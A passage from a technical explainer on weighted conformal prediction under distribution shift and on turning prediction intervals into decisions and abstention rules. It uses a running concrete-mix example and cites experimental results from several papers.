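Probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4 give the weights 0.5, 2 and 3 used above. Unequal sample sizes only multiply every weight by the same constant.

The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, particularly near 1, because a probability p gives a weight of p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 49 to 99, and p = 1 makes it infinite. In the aerofoil test, about 2% of a random forest's probabilities were exactly 1, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Average coverage was then 91.0%, the same as with logistic regression.

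With estimated weights, the method is valid for the deployment distribution that those weights imply. If Q is the true deployment distribution and Q̂ the implied one, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

as Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It is at most the source average of |w − ŵ|. The proof requires the developer to fit the classifier on inputs outside the calibration set. In large samples this may not matter much. For density ratios with a fixed parametric form, Pournaderi finds that including the calibration inputs does no harm to a first approximation, and can even make coverage less variable than the true ratios would.

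Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a robot's world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a given movement. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed image features. The data were 192 recorded steps from a real robot arm, and the model's errors were larger on larger movements. They drew small movements more often for calibration and large ones more often for deployment, which created covariate shifts of increasing strength without changing the model. Each run used 500 calibration draws, and the target coverage was 90%.

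| Distance between source and deployment (TV) | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, estimated weights | Coverage, estimated weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the estimated weights did as well as the true ones, which gave 91.0%. But estimating them was easy because the classifier's only input was the variable that created the shift, and its form matched the true ratio exactly. In practice, users also can't compute TV(Q, Q̂) because they don't know Q. Mittal and Gupta derive a second bound from the classifier's excess loss, but here it guaranteed only 66.5% under the strongest shift.

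### Limiting the weights

When a few weights dominate, developers often cap them. This makes the quantile steadier, but the capped weights correspond to a different deployment distribution. Under the strongest shift in the robot test, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. The distance between the true deployment distribution and the one implied by the weights rose from 0.9% to 18.7%. The cap reduced the weight of the largest movements, where the errors were also largest.

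Kernel mean matching makes the same trade-off more explicitly. It chooses weights without a classifier, so that the weighted averages of many smooth functions over the calibration inputs match their averages over the deployment inputs, and it caps each weight. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) bounds the resulting coverage error by the remaining mismatch plus a term proportional to 1/√n_eff. Lowering the cap usually reduces the second term but increases the mismatch. The paper's version leaves out the share at infinity, so the exact guarantee for small samples does not apply to it.

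The comparison used five tasks in which models predict molecular properties, with the 15% of molecules farthest from the dataset's centre as the deployment data. These were classification tasks, so the model returned a set of classes instead of an interval. The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Task | Equal weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Matching on a selected half |
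|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Toxicity | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Entry to the brain | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Heart toxicity | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Action against HIV | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

On the HIV task, classifier weights and separate estimates of the two densities both gave worse coverage than no weights, and the separate estimates left a coverage gap of 0.291. Kernel mean matching beat equal weights on every task but still left a gap of 0.319 on the brain-entry task. The last column is not directly comparable because that version makes predictions only for the half of the molecules that overlap best with the calibration data.

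Computing the ratio from fewer inputs can also steady the weights. If ash content has shifted but doesn't affect the outcome, weighting by it wastes calibration data. In Pournaderi's simulation, keeping only the one combination of inputs that affected the outcome reduced the share of infinite intervals from 38% to 8%, with coverage of 92.3% for a 90% target. The risk is dropping an input that does affect the outcome. The builder's high-ash mixes have larger over-predictions, so leaving ash out of the weights would return the bound to 36 MPa and lower the coverage for the planned mixes.

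A large effective sample size also does not prove that the weights are right. In an image-classification test in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026), a badly specified classifier produced weights that were too equal. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set, so it did not reveal the problem. The tested rule was meant to exceed its target error rate in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 28% with these weights and 7% with the true ones.

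### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so the bound from the builder's one set may cover much less than 80% of future mixes, even if the weights are perfect.

The builder's nine mixes show how common this is, even without a shift. Split conformal prediction uses the eighth smallest over-prediction. Its true coverage is below 80% whenever at least eight of the nine over-predictions fall below the true 80th percentile, which has a probability of

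9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ = 0.44.

Coverage averages exactly 80% across calibration sets, but 44% of sets give a bound that covers less than 80% of future mixes. Using the largest over-prediction instead would cut that share to 0.8⁹, or 13%. To get it below 5% this way, the builder would need at least 14 mixes.

Lou and Luo measured the same effect under covariate shift. In their simulation, the noise grew with the input, and large inputs were more common in deployment. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew 200 calibration examples, estimated the weights and set one interval width for all inputs. The intervals were meant to miss at most 10% of outcomes.

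| Rule | Average miss rate | Trials with a miss rate above 10% | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, aims to meet the target in 95% of trials | 14.4% | 92.3% | 9.35 |
| Weighted, controls the average | 9.5% | 42.8% | 10.98 |
| Weighted Bayesian, aims to meet the target in 95% of trials | 5.0% | 5.0% | 13.41 |

The second rule did what it promised, since its average miss rate was below 10%. But a user with a single calibration set had a 42.8% chance of a higher miss rate. Weighted Bayesian conformal prediction reduced this chance to 5.0%, with intervals 22% wider. It works as follows:

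1. Multiply each weight, including one for the unseen case, by a random number from an exponential distribution, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives one plausible version of the deployment distribution.
2. Find the smallest threshold for which the miss rate is at most α in that version, counting the unseen case as a miss.
3. Repeat many times and take the threshold that is large enough in 95% of the versions.
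4. Use this threshold or the ordinary weighted one, whichever is larger.

If the calibration set is too small, no finite threshold is large enough and the method abstains. In a classification test with ten calibration examples, it abstained in 93% of trials.

The method also did well on a natural shift, where the task was to predict household wealth from satellite images in countries missing from the calibration data. The Bayesian rule exceeded the target miss rate in 1.6% of cases, compared with 18.7% for the rule that controls the average, but the Bayesian intervals were 14% wider. Lou and Luo included only data splits with enough overlap between countries, so these figures do not cover the hardest cases.

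The random draws account only for chance variation in the calibration sample, not for error in the estimated weights. Lou and Luo prove a separate bound that includes this error, multiplied by a measure of how much the miss rate varies between inputs. Weight errors therefore do little harm if the intervals already adapt well to each input, which is a reason to start from a score such as the one used in conformalised quantile regression.

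Average coverage may be enough for a single decision about one mix. If the builder will use one calibration set to approve hundreds of mixes, a poor set affects all of them, so the extra interval width is easier to justify.

### When the relation itself changes

Weights that depend only on the inputs cannot correct conditional shift. They adjust for how common each input is, but the errors at each input still come from the source data.

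Suppose the builder's cement supplier changes its product and every recipe becomes 4 MPa weaker. The recipes are the same, so the weights and the 33 MPa bound don't change. That bound allows for an over-prediction of up to 8 MPa. The nine over-predictions would now be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 MPa. Those of 8 MPa or less carry 5 of the 9 units of weight, so coverage would be roughly 56%. As Lou and Luo stress, every check based on unlabelled deployment data can look normal in such a case, so only measured outcomes can reveal the change.

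An unrecorded input can cause the same problem. In an example from Pournaderi, two kinds of input are equally common in the source data, with outcomes that average 0 and 3, but only the first kind occurs in deployment. If the recorded data do not distinguish the two kinds, weighting cannot correct for the shift.

It is still possible to limit the damage without knowing what changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance, with a weight of 1 for the new case. If the examples are independent, then

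lost coverage ≤ 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the error distributions of calibration example i and the new case. A more general form covers dependent data. The bound makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it includes conditional shift. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, all the dᵢ are zero and the fixed weights cost no coverage. Density-ratio weights lack this protection when they are wrong.

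Suppose five of the builder's nine tests used the new cement, with dᵢ = 0.02, and four used the old cement, with dᵢ = 0.2. With equal weights, the lost coverage is at most 2 × 0.9/10, or 18 percentage points. Lowering the weight of each old-cement test to 0.1 reduces the limit to 2 × 0.18/6.4, or about 6 points, so coverage is at least 74%. Setting all nine weights to zero would remove the loss but make the interval infinite.

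The builder cannot compute these distances without outcomes from the new cement. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge is enough to choose sensible weights, such as ones that shrink steadily with the age of the data. On records of Australian electricity use, their method kept coverage near 90% through a long period when the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that level.

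Fixed weights help only if some of the calibration data resemble the new case. If all nine tests had used the old cement, with dᵢ = 0.2, a finite 80% bound would need at least 80% of the total weight on those tests. The limit on lost coverage would be at least 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32 percentage points, whatever weights the builder chose. To guarantee higher coverage, the builder would have to test mixes made with the new cement.

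## Turning an interval into an action

For a mix that must reach 35 MPa, split conformal prediction gives the builder an 80% lower bound of 36 MPa, and the weighted version gives 33 MPa for a high-ash mix. Whether 80% is the right level depends on the consequences of accepting a mix that is too weak and of rejecting one that is strong enough.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the new mix reaches 35 MPa. The new mix earns 10 if it does and −50 if it doesn't, while the proven mix always earns −2. On average, the new mix is the better choice if

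10p − 50(1 − p) > −2.

This simplifies to 60p > 48, or p > 0.8. The threshold is high because accepting a weak mix loses 48 (the difference between −2 and −50), while rejecting a strong one loses only 12 (the difference between 10 and −2). The break-even probability is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 48/(48 + 12) = 0.8.

The probability of reaching 35 MPa is at least 0.8 when the 20th percentile of the strength is at least 35 MPa. The builder therefore needs this percentile rather than the mean, which squared-error regression estimates. An accurate 80% lower bound is the 20th percentile, so α = 0.2 suits these payoffs. If a weak mix cost 500 instead of 50, the break-even probability would be 0.976, and a finite conformal bound at that level would require at least 42 calibration mixes.

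When the action is an amount, unequal costs also make the best choice a quantile. Suppose a grid operator loses 4 for every megawatt of reserve power it lacks and 1 for every megawatt it buys but doesn't need. One more megawatt saves 4 if demand exceeds the amount already bought, and wastes 1 otherwise. These effects balance when the chance of a shortage is 20%, so the operator should buy enough reserve to meet the 80th percentile of demand.

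### Three decision rules

Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, compares three rules for choosing an action:

- Maximise the expected payoff. This requires the probability of every outcome that affects the payoff.
- Maximise a quantile of the payoff. For each action, find the highest payoff that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α, and take the action for which this is highest. In finance this quantile is the value at risk.
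- Maximise the worst payoff over the prediction interval. This is the max-min rule, and it requires only the interval.

With a lower bound of 36 MPa, every strength in the interval is above 35, so the new mix's worst payoff is +10. Max-min selects the new mix because this is better than the proven mix's −2. With a lower bound of 33 MPa, the interval includes strengths below 35, so the new mix's worst payoff is −50 and max-min selects the proven mix. Max-min also selects the proven mix when the interval is infinite, so the builder needs no extra rule for mixes without a finite bound. The 33 MPa bound applies to the planned high-ash mixes.

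If α = 0.2 and the bound is accurate, all three rules give the same answer here. They differ when the stakes change:

| Rule | Accept if a weak mix costs 50 | Accept if a weak mix costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | p above 0.8 | p above 0.976 |
| Highest payoff reached with probability 0.8 | p at least 0.8 | p at least 0.8 |
| Max-min with an 80% interval | Bound at least 35 MPa | Bound at least 35 MPa |

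The tenfold increase in cost does not affect the second and third rules. As Simeone points out, value at risk limits how often an action fails but not how badly. One alternative is conditional value at risk, the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, it would require p above 0.96 for a cost of 50 and above 0.995 for a cost of 500. The builder could also keep max-min and choose a smaller α to account for the higher cost.

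### When coverage is all one knows

Max-min is the best rule for one kind of decision maker, although it is often criticised as too pessimistic. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who knows nothing about the outcomes except the prediction set for each case and its coverage. This person gives each decision a certificate, which is a payoff the decision should reach. At most a share α of the certificates may turn out wrong, and the aim is to make them as high as possible on average.

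For α below 0.5, Kiyani and colleagues prove that no rule has a better guaranteed result than max-min. The proof has two parts:

1. Whatever action a rule chooses for a given set, the true outcome could always be the member of the set that is worst for that action. Coverage would then be 100%, so the decision maker cannot rule this out. No rule can therefore guarantee more than the best worst-case payoff.
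2. Max-min achieves that payoff. Whenever the outcome is in the set, the payoff is at least the worst one in the set, and this happens with probability at least 1 − α.

A second theorem shows that sets can carry all the information this decision maker needs. The construction starts with the best policy available to someone who knows the probabilities fully. For each input, it forms the set of all outcomes for which the policy's action yields at least its certificate. These sets have coverage of 1 − α because the certificates hold that often, and applying max-min to them gives certificates at least as high. The result requires sets designed for the payoffs, so an ordinary conformal interval can lose information. For the builder, the ideal set is "35 MPa or more" for a mix worth accepting and "any strength" for one that should be rejected.

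### Risk-Averse Calibration

Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) estimates such sets from data. It works as follows:

1. Train a model that gives a probability for every possible outcome.
2. For each input x and coverage level t, find the payoff that each action reaches with probability t according to the model. Keep the best action and call its payoff θ(x, t).
3. Set a price β for coverage, and give each input the level t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt.
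4. Put into the set every outcome for which the chosen action pays at least θ(x, t).
5. Find the smallest β for which a share of at least 1 − α of the outcomes fall inside their sets. The new case counts too, so repeat this step for each outcome it could have, and keep the outcomes that fall inside.
6. Apply max-min to the resulting set.

If the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model's probabilities are. A better model gives higher certificates.

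Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays of patients with pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity or none of these. The options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing, with payoffs from 0 to 10. For a COVID-19 patient, quarantine was worth 10, testing 8 and no action 0. A rule that maximised expected payoff using calibrated probabilities had the highest average payoff, but it took no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, RAC reduced this share to below 10%, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower.

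In a second test, the choice was whether to recommend a film. The payoff was the user's rating, from 1 to 5, minus 3 for a recommendation, and 0 for no recommendation. With α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2, but its average payoff was 15% lower. In both tests, RAC had a higher average payoff than max-min with other conformal sets.

The COVID-19 result depends heavily on the chosen payoffs. For a healthy patient, taking no action has a payoff of 10 and testing has a payoff of 4. If a patient either is healthy or has COVID-19, taking no action has a higher expected payoff than testing once the chance of being healthy exceeds 57%. If missing a case is worse than these payoffs imply, the most direct remedy is to change them.

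### Continuous outcomes and shifted data

Both experiments used classification tasks and random splits, so they don't show how RAC performs on regression or under shift. Simeone's max-min proofs for a single input also apply to continuous outcomes. If the payoff never falls as strength rises, the worst payoff is at the lower end of the interval, so one lower bound is enough. RAC is harder to transfer to regression because it repeats its calibration for every possible outcome. The builder can avoid this problem because the payoffs depend only on whether the mix reaches 35 MPa, which leaves two outcomes.

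The max-min guarantee holds under shift as long as there is coverage in deployment, which weighted conformal prediction can provide under the conditions in the previous section. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) combines the max-min rule with weighted conformal prediction for records of decisions made under an older policy. Its algorithm keeps the calibration cases where the old action matches the one the new policy would choose. It then weights each case by the inverse of the old policy's probability of choosing that action.

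If coverage falls in deployment, the payoff guarantee weakens too. In the earlier example, a change of cement cut coverage to about 56%, but max-min would still choose as if the bound held 80% of the time.

### Outcomes outside the interval

Max-min takes no account of what happens when the outcome falls outside the interval. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about a quantile of the payoff, but rare failures can dominate the average. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the worst expected loss that is consistent with coverage. For a given action, let L_in be the largest loss inside the set and L_out the largest loss outside it. The worst expected loss is

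L_in + α · max(L_out − L_in, 0).

Their rule chooses the action for which this is lowest. In the builder's case, with a bound of 36 MPa, the worst expected payoff of the new mix is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, the same as for the proven mix. If a weak mix cost 500, the new mix's worst expected payoff would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500 = −92. Wang and Dobriban's rule would then reject the new mix, while max-min would still accept it.

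They used the same X-ray data to compare their full method with RAC. With the original payoffs restated as losses, their method made fewer critical mistakes but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α increased, whereas their method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Their method's average loss nearly matched that of the rule that maximises expected payoff. In a simplified driving task, RAC's average loss also began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

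The formula assumes that coverage holds at every input, which conformal prediction does not guarantee. The experiments suggest that the rule is still useful when coverage holds only on average, but they do not include distribution shift.

### Intervals or probabilities

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so someone who wants the highest expected payoff has no single best way to use it. Suppose the 95% lower bound for the new mix is 33 MPa. The probability of reaching 35 MPa could still be 94% or 40%. Max-min rejects the new mix in both cases, although its expected payoff is +6.4 in the first and −26 in the second.

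For a yes-or-no decision, the builder can avoid this loss by choosing α from the break-even probability. If an accurate 80% bound is below 35 MPa, the probability of reaching 35 is at most 0.8, and the proven mix is at least as good. But with several actions, there may be several break-even points, and no single bound works for all of them. Kiyani and colleagues' theorem resolves the objection only for people who want a payoff they can rely on with probability 1 − α. Hullman and colleagues accept that this may be a reasonable aim in medicine.

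Another reply is that good probabilities are hard to get. For classification, Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of classes. Calibrated probabilities can also be uninformative. A forecast that gives every mix a 70% chance of being strong enough is calibrated if 70% of them are, but it cannot separate strong mixes from weak ones. This reply is weaker under shift, because both probabilities and intervals depend on source data that may no longer be representative.

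The builder can get rough probabilities from the weighted errors. A mix predicted at 41 MPa reaches 35 if the model over-predicts by 6 or less. For the high-ash mix with weight 2, calibration errors in that range carry 64% of the total weight. The error of 8 carries 18%, and the new mix's unknown error carries the other 18%. The estimated probability of success is therefore between 0.64 and 0.82, and the expected payoff is between −11.8 and −0.9. Most of this range is worse than the proven mix's −2, so falling back is sensible, but the case for it is less clear than under the max-min rule.

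Conformal predictive distributions develop this idea into a full method. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Vovk and Bendtsen with first using them for decisions, in 2018. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) instead builds a set of probability distributions that contains the true one with a stated probability, and uses this set to certify an expected cost. Both approaches need exchangeable data for their basic guarantees.

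### The price of caution

A builder who demands more than the break-even probability gives up some payoff in ordinary cases. Suppose the builder accepts only mixes with at least a 90% chance of reaching 35 MPa. A mix with an 85% chance has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = +1, but the builder uses the proven mix instead and gets −2. The extra caution lowers the expected payoff by 3 and avoids 0.15 failures on average, which is a reduction of 20 for each failure avoided.

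The stricter requirement makes sense if a failure is worse than the payoff table implies. Replacing 50 in the break-even equation with an unknown cost F gives

F = (10p + 2) / (1 − p).

| Required probability of reaching 35 MPa | Cost of a weak mix that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50 |
| 90% | 110 |
| 95% | 230 |
| 99% | 1,190 |

A builder who uses a 95% bound out of habit acts as if a weak mix cost 230. That may be right if the table left out legal costs or danger to people, but it is better to add those costs to the table than to hide them in α. Doubt about coverage is a separate reason for caution. If a shift could reduce coverage by up to five percentage points, an 85% bound would keep it at 80% or above.

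Developers can measure how much extra caution reduces the average payoff by comparing results on labelled data with and without it. The reductions of under 5% and 15% in Kiyani and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. They apply to the tested data, and caution may reduce the payoff more in deployment if wider intervals cause more fallbacks.

### Conformal robust optimisation

Some decisions involve choosing several amounts at once. *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dividing money between investments with uncertain returns. Conformal robust optimisation extends max-min to these problems. It builds a conformal set for all the uncertain quantities together and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. With probability at least 1 − α, the actual loss is no larger than this worst case.

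The shape of the set can change the decision. Suppose two investments have predicted returns of 6% and 5%, and a box-shaped set allows each return to be up to two points lower than predicted. The worst case then lowers every portfolio's return by two points, so the rule puts all the money into the first investment, as it would without any allowance for error.

A round set instead limits the combined error, so the two returns cannot both fall by two points. If the square root of the sum of the squared errors is at most two points, putting everything into the first investment returns at least 4%. An equal split returns at least 5.5 − 1.4 = 4.1%, so the rule now spreads the money.

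*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns the shape of the set from data to minimize the worst-case loss at a given coverage. Bao and colleagues choose between prediction models by the average loss of the resulting decisions rather than by the size of the sets. Their faster algorithm meets the coverage target only approximately in small samples, but a second version keeps the exact guarantee for exchangeable data.

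### Failures among accepted cases

Coverage is an average over all cases, but the builder loses money only on the mixes that are accepted. Suppose the builder computes 80% bounds for 100 mixes, so about 20 strengths may fall below their bounds. If only 25 mixes have bounds of at least 35 MPa, the builder accepts those 25, and all 20 misses could be among them. If those 20 mixes were also weaker than 35 MPa, the accepted mixes would earn 5 × 10 − 20 × 50 = −950, while the proven mix would have earned −50.

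Misses can cluster in this way because the builder accepts mixes with high predictions, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage among cases selected for a high prediction may be far below the stated level.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) demonstrates this with a search for molecules that act against HIV, where only 3% of the candidates were active. The natural rule of pursuing each molecule whose prediction set contains only the label "active" led to a very high error rate among the selected molecules, even though overall coverage was almost exactly as intended. According to *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), more than 30% of these sets were wrong when the target was 1%.

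RAC is also exposed to this problem because it aims for the highest certificates that average coverage allows. Suppose half of the builder's 100 mixes have a 98% chance of reaching 35 MPa and half have a 62% chance. Accepting all of them gives 1 + 19 = 20 expected failures, which just meets the 80% target. With accurate probabilities, RAC would therefore accept every mix. But each weaker mix has an expected payoff of 0.62 × 10 − 0.38 × 50 = −12.8, so the proven mix would be much better.

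Fallback decisions can also hide failures. The proven mix yields −2 regardless of the new mix's strength, so its certificate is never wrong. If half of all cases get the proven mix, 40% of the accepted new mixes can fail while the overall failure rate is still 20%.

In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) found that, with a target miss rate of 5% in the X-ray task, RAC missed too often for some actions and less often than necessary for others. Their method calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so that coverage holds among the cases assigned that action. It met the target for every action, with slightly lower certificates than RAC. The average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four diagnoses, but sets that large would do little to help a doctor narrow the diagnosis.

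## When to abstain, and what to do instead

A decision layer that may abstain needs a rule for which predictions to use and a plan for the remaining cases. Selective regression pairs a model f with a selector g(x), which is 1 if the decision layer uses the prediction and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers describe the result:

answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective error = E[(Y − f(X))² · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

Papers such as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) call the answer rate "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a prediction interval. A good selector sets aside the cases with the largest expected errors, so answering fewer cases lowers the error on those it does answer. Most of this research concerns classifiers, and even there *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes covariate shift as underexplored.

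### A cost or a budget for abstaining

Suppose abstaining costs λ, in the units of squared error. Answering at input x has an expected cost of

Var(Y | x) + (μ(x) − f(x))².

The choice at one input doesn't affect the cost at any other, so the total cost is lowest if the decision layer abstains exactly where this expected squared error exceeds λ. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves this rule for the best possible model, which predicts μ(x), so its expected squared error is the variance at x.

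A real model also has an error in its mean. Suppose the builder considers abstaining as bad as a squared error of 25 MPa², and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 MPa. The noise alone contributes 16 MPa² to the expected squared error, so the prediction is worth using only if its mean is off by less than 3 MPa. If the mean of an extrapolated prediction is 4 MPa too high, the expected squared error is 32 MPa², and the builder should abstain even though the variance alone would not justify it.

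Denis and colleagues estimate the variance by fitting a second model to the squared errors of the first. This can detect misfit within the source data, but outside that data the second model has to extrapolate too.

A fixed penalty for abstaining also doesn't limit how often the model abstains. If people handle the cases it sets aside, their time may be the real constraint. Denis and colleagues let the user fix the share ε of cases to set aside. They compute the estimated variance for N unlabelled inputs and set the threshold so that a share ε of the estimates lies above it. The actual abstention rate then misses its target by an amount of order 1/√N. Under covariate shift, those inputs must come from deployment. But with a fixed share, the model keeps answering the remaining cases however inaccurate it becomes.

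### Signals for abstaining

The expected error in deployment is unknown, so a selector needs a substitute.

| Signal | When to abstain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | The interval is wide | Wrong predictions with narrow intervals |
| Ensemble disagreement | The networks' predictions differ | Errors that all the networks share |
| Distance to the source data | The nearest source input is far away | Errors close to source inputs |
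| Density ratio | The input is much more common in deployment | Whether the model is accurate there |

Interval width would have been a poor signal for abstaining on Lawal and colleagues' building data, where the tree-based intervals missed nearly every outcome without widening to match. Disagreement among the members of their deep ensemble ranked the errors fairly well but underestimated their size, so it may be more useful for choosing which cases to review first than for deciding how many to review.

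An input's distance from the source data can be used to bound the model's error if there is a known limit on how fast the error grows with distance. Suppose the model's mean is off by at most 1 MPa at 28 days, and this error can grow by at most 0.05 MPa a day. At 90 days, the error is at most 1 + 62 × 0.05 = 4.1 MPa. The growth limit has to come from knowledge of concrete, because the source data stop at 28 days. Distance also depends on the units of each input, and differences in inputs that don't affect strength can make it large.

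The density ratio suits someone who knows only the model's average cost on source inputs. Call that average 1. All the cost could fall on inputs that are w(x) times as common in deployment, which would multiply it by w(x). Using each prediction with probability min(1, t/w(x)) keeps the model's expected cost in deployment at or below t. If abstaining costs k, the worst-case total is

t + k · (deployment average of max(0, 1 − t/w(x))).

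For k above 1 and a smoothly varying ratio, the best t is the value that a fraction 1/k of source inputs exceed. With k = 10, the decision layer would always use the model on inputs whose ratio is below the 90th percentile in the source data, and use it less often as the ratio rises above that. It would never use the model where there are no source data.

This rule is very cautious because it assumes the model's errors fall in the worst possible place. It also leaves some decisions to chance. Including the date as an input would make every new case look unprecedented, so the rule would always abstain.

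An infinite conformal interval is another signal to abstain, and it makes the max-min rule choose the fallback. The reward-predicting networks described earlier can abstain without a separate signal, but only when their drift favours the safe action. None of these signals reliably detects conditional shift, because the inputs can look normal while the outcomes change.

### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

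*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) makes abstention part of the definition of learning. An opponent picks the true function from a known class and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either predict within ε of the true value or answer "I don't know" and observe the outcome, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, no prediction may be off by more than ε, and the number of "I don't know" answers must be bounded.

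In their example, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights. The learner has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a road with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. A road with (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, so the learner must say "I don't know". Ordinary regression might settle on three weights of 1, which fit both observations, and predict a cost of 1, although the true cost in the example is 0.

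Without noise, a learner of linear functions with d inputs needs to say "I don't know" at most d times. With noise, the known bound grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16. Even learning a single probability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes up to 738 observations under the paper's bound, which is more tests than a builder could run on one recipe.

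The guarantee holds under both covariate shift and extrapolation because the opponent may choose any input. It assumes that the class contains the true function and that this function never changes. If the class contains only straight lines and concrete stops gaining strength after day 28, the learner can make a confident but wrong prediction for day 90.

Forbidding all mistakes can greatly increase how often a learner must abstain. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers functions that are positive for just one of 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that may never be wrong might have to say "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times before it finds that input, while a learner allowed one mistake can predict "negative" until it is wrong and never needs to abstain.

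For any finite class H of yes-or-no functions, allowing one mistake reduces the bound on abstentions from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). For a million functions, the bound drops from 999,999 to about 1,414. The learner follows the majority of the functions still consistent with the data when the minority is small, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention therefore rules out many functions, and a mistake leaves only the small minority. Whether to allow the mistake depends on how much harm it would do.

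### Controlling the risk among accepted cases

Average coverage allows failures to cluster among accepted cases. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, limit the loss on those cases directly. Their framework, SCoRE, accepts any loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and controls one of two risks:

- Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per case, with abstentions counted as zero. It suits someone with a fixed budget for total losses.
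- Selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per accepted case. It suits someone who wants to accept only low-risk cases.

For the builder, the loss is 1 if an accepted mix turns out weaker than 35 MPa. With 100 mixes and a limit of 0.2, controlling the marginal risk allows 20 expected failures even if the builder accepts only 25 mixes, while controlling the selective risk allows about five. The builder needs to control the selective risk, because accepted mixes do worse than the proven mix once more than 20% of them fail.

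To control the marginal risk, SCoRE ranks cases by a score, with lower scores for cases that look safer. It accepts a new case if

(1 + total loss of calibration cases with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 allows for the new case's unknown loss. With nine tested mixes and α = 0.2, SCoRE accepts a new mix if at most one of the tested mixes that looked at least as safe as the new one was too weak. The guarantee holds for any score if the data are exchangeable, but a poor score makes SCoRE abstain more often.

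To bound the selective risk, SCoRE gives each of the m new cases an e-value, a non-negative number E whose product with the case's unknown loss L has an expected value of at most 1. A large E is therefore evidence of a small loss. SCoRE accepts the largest group of r cases in which every E is at least m/(αr). For example, to accept 25 of 100 mixes at α = 0.2, each of the 25 needs an e-value of at least 20. Each accepted loss is then at most αr/m times L·E, so the average accepted loss is at most α times the average of L·E over all m cases. Since that average of L·E has an expected value of at most 1, the expected value of the average accepted loss is at most α.

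Under covariate shift, SCoRE weights the calibration losses by their density ratios. The guarantee holds for any sample size when the ratios are known, but Bai and Jin prove it only in the limit of large samples when they are estimated. They tested estimated weights on drug candidates, where the loss was the cost of developing an inactive molecule. Both risks stayed under control in this test and in simulations with three other shifts. However, the shift in the drug test was mild, favouring some molecular weights over others by less than a factor of two. The power-plant shift described earlier gave some hours about twenty times the weight of others.

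### When no certificate is possible

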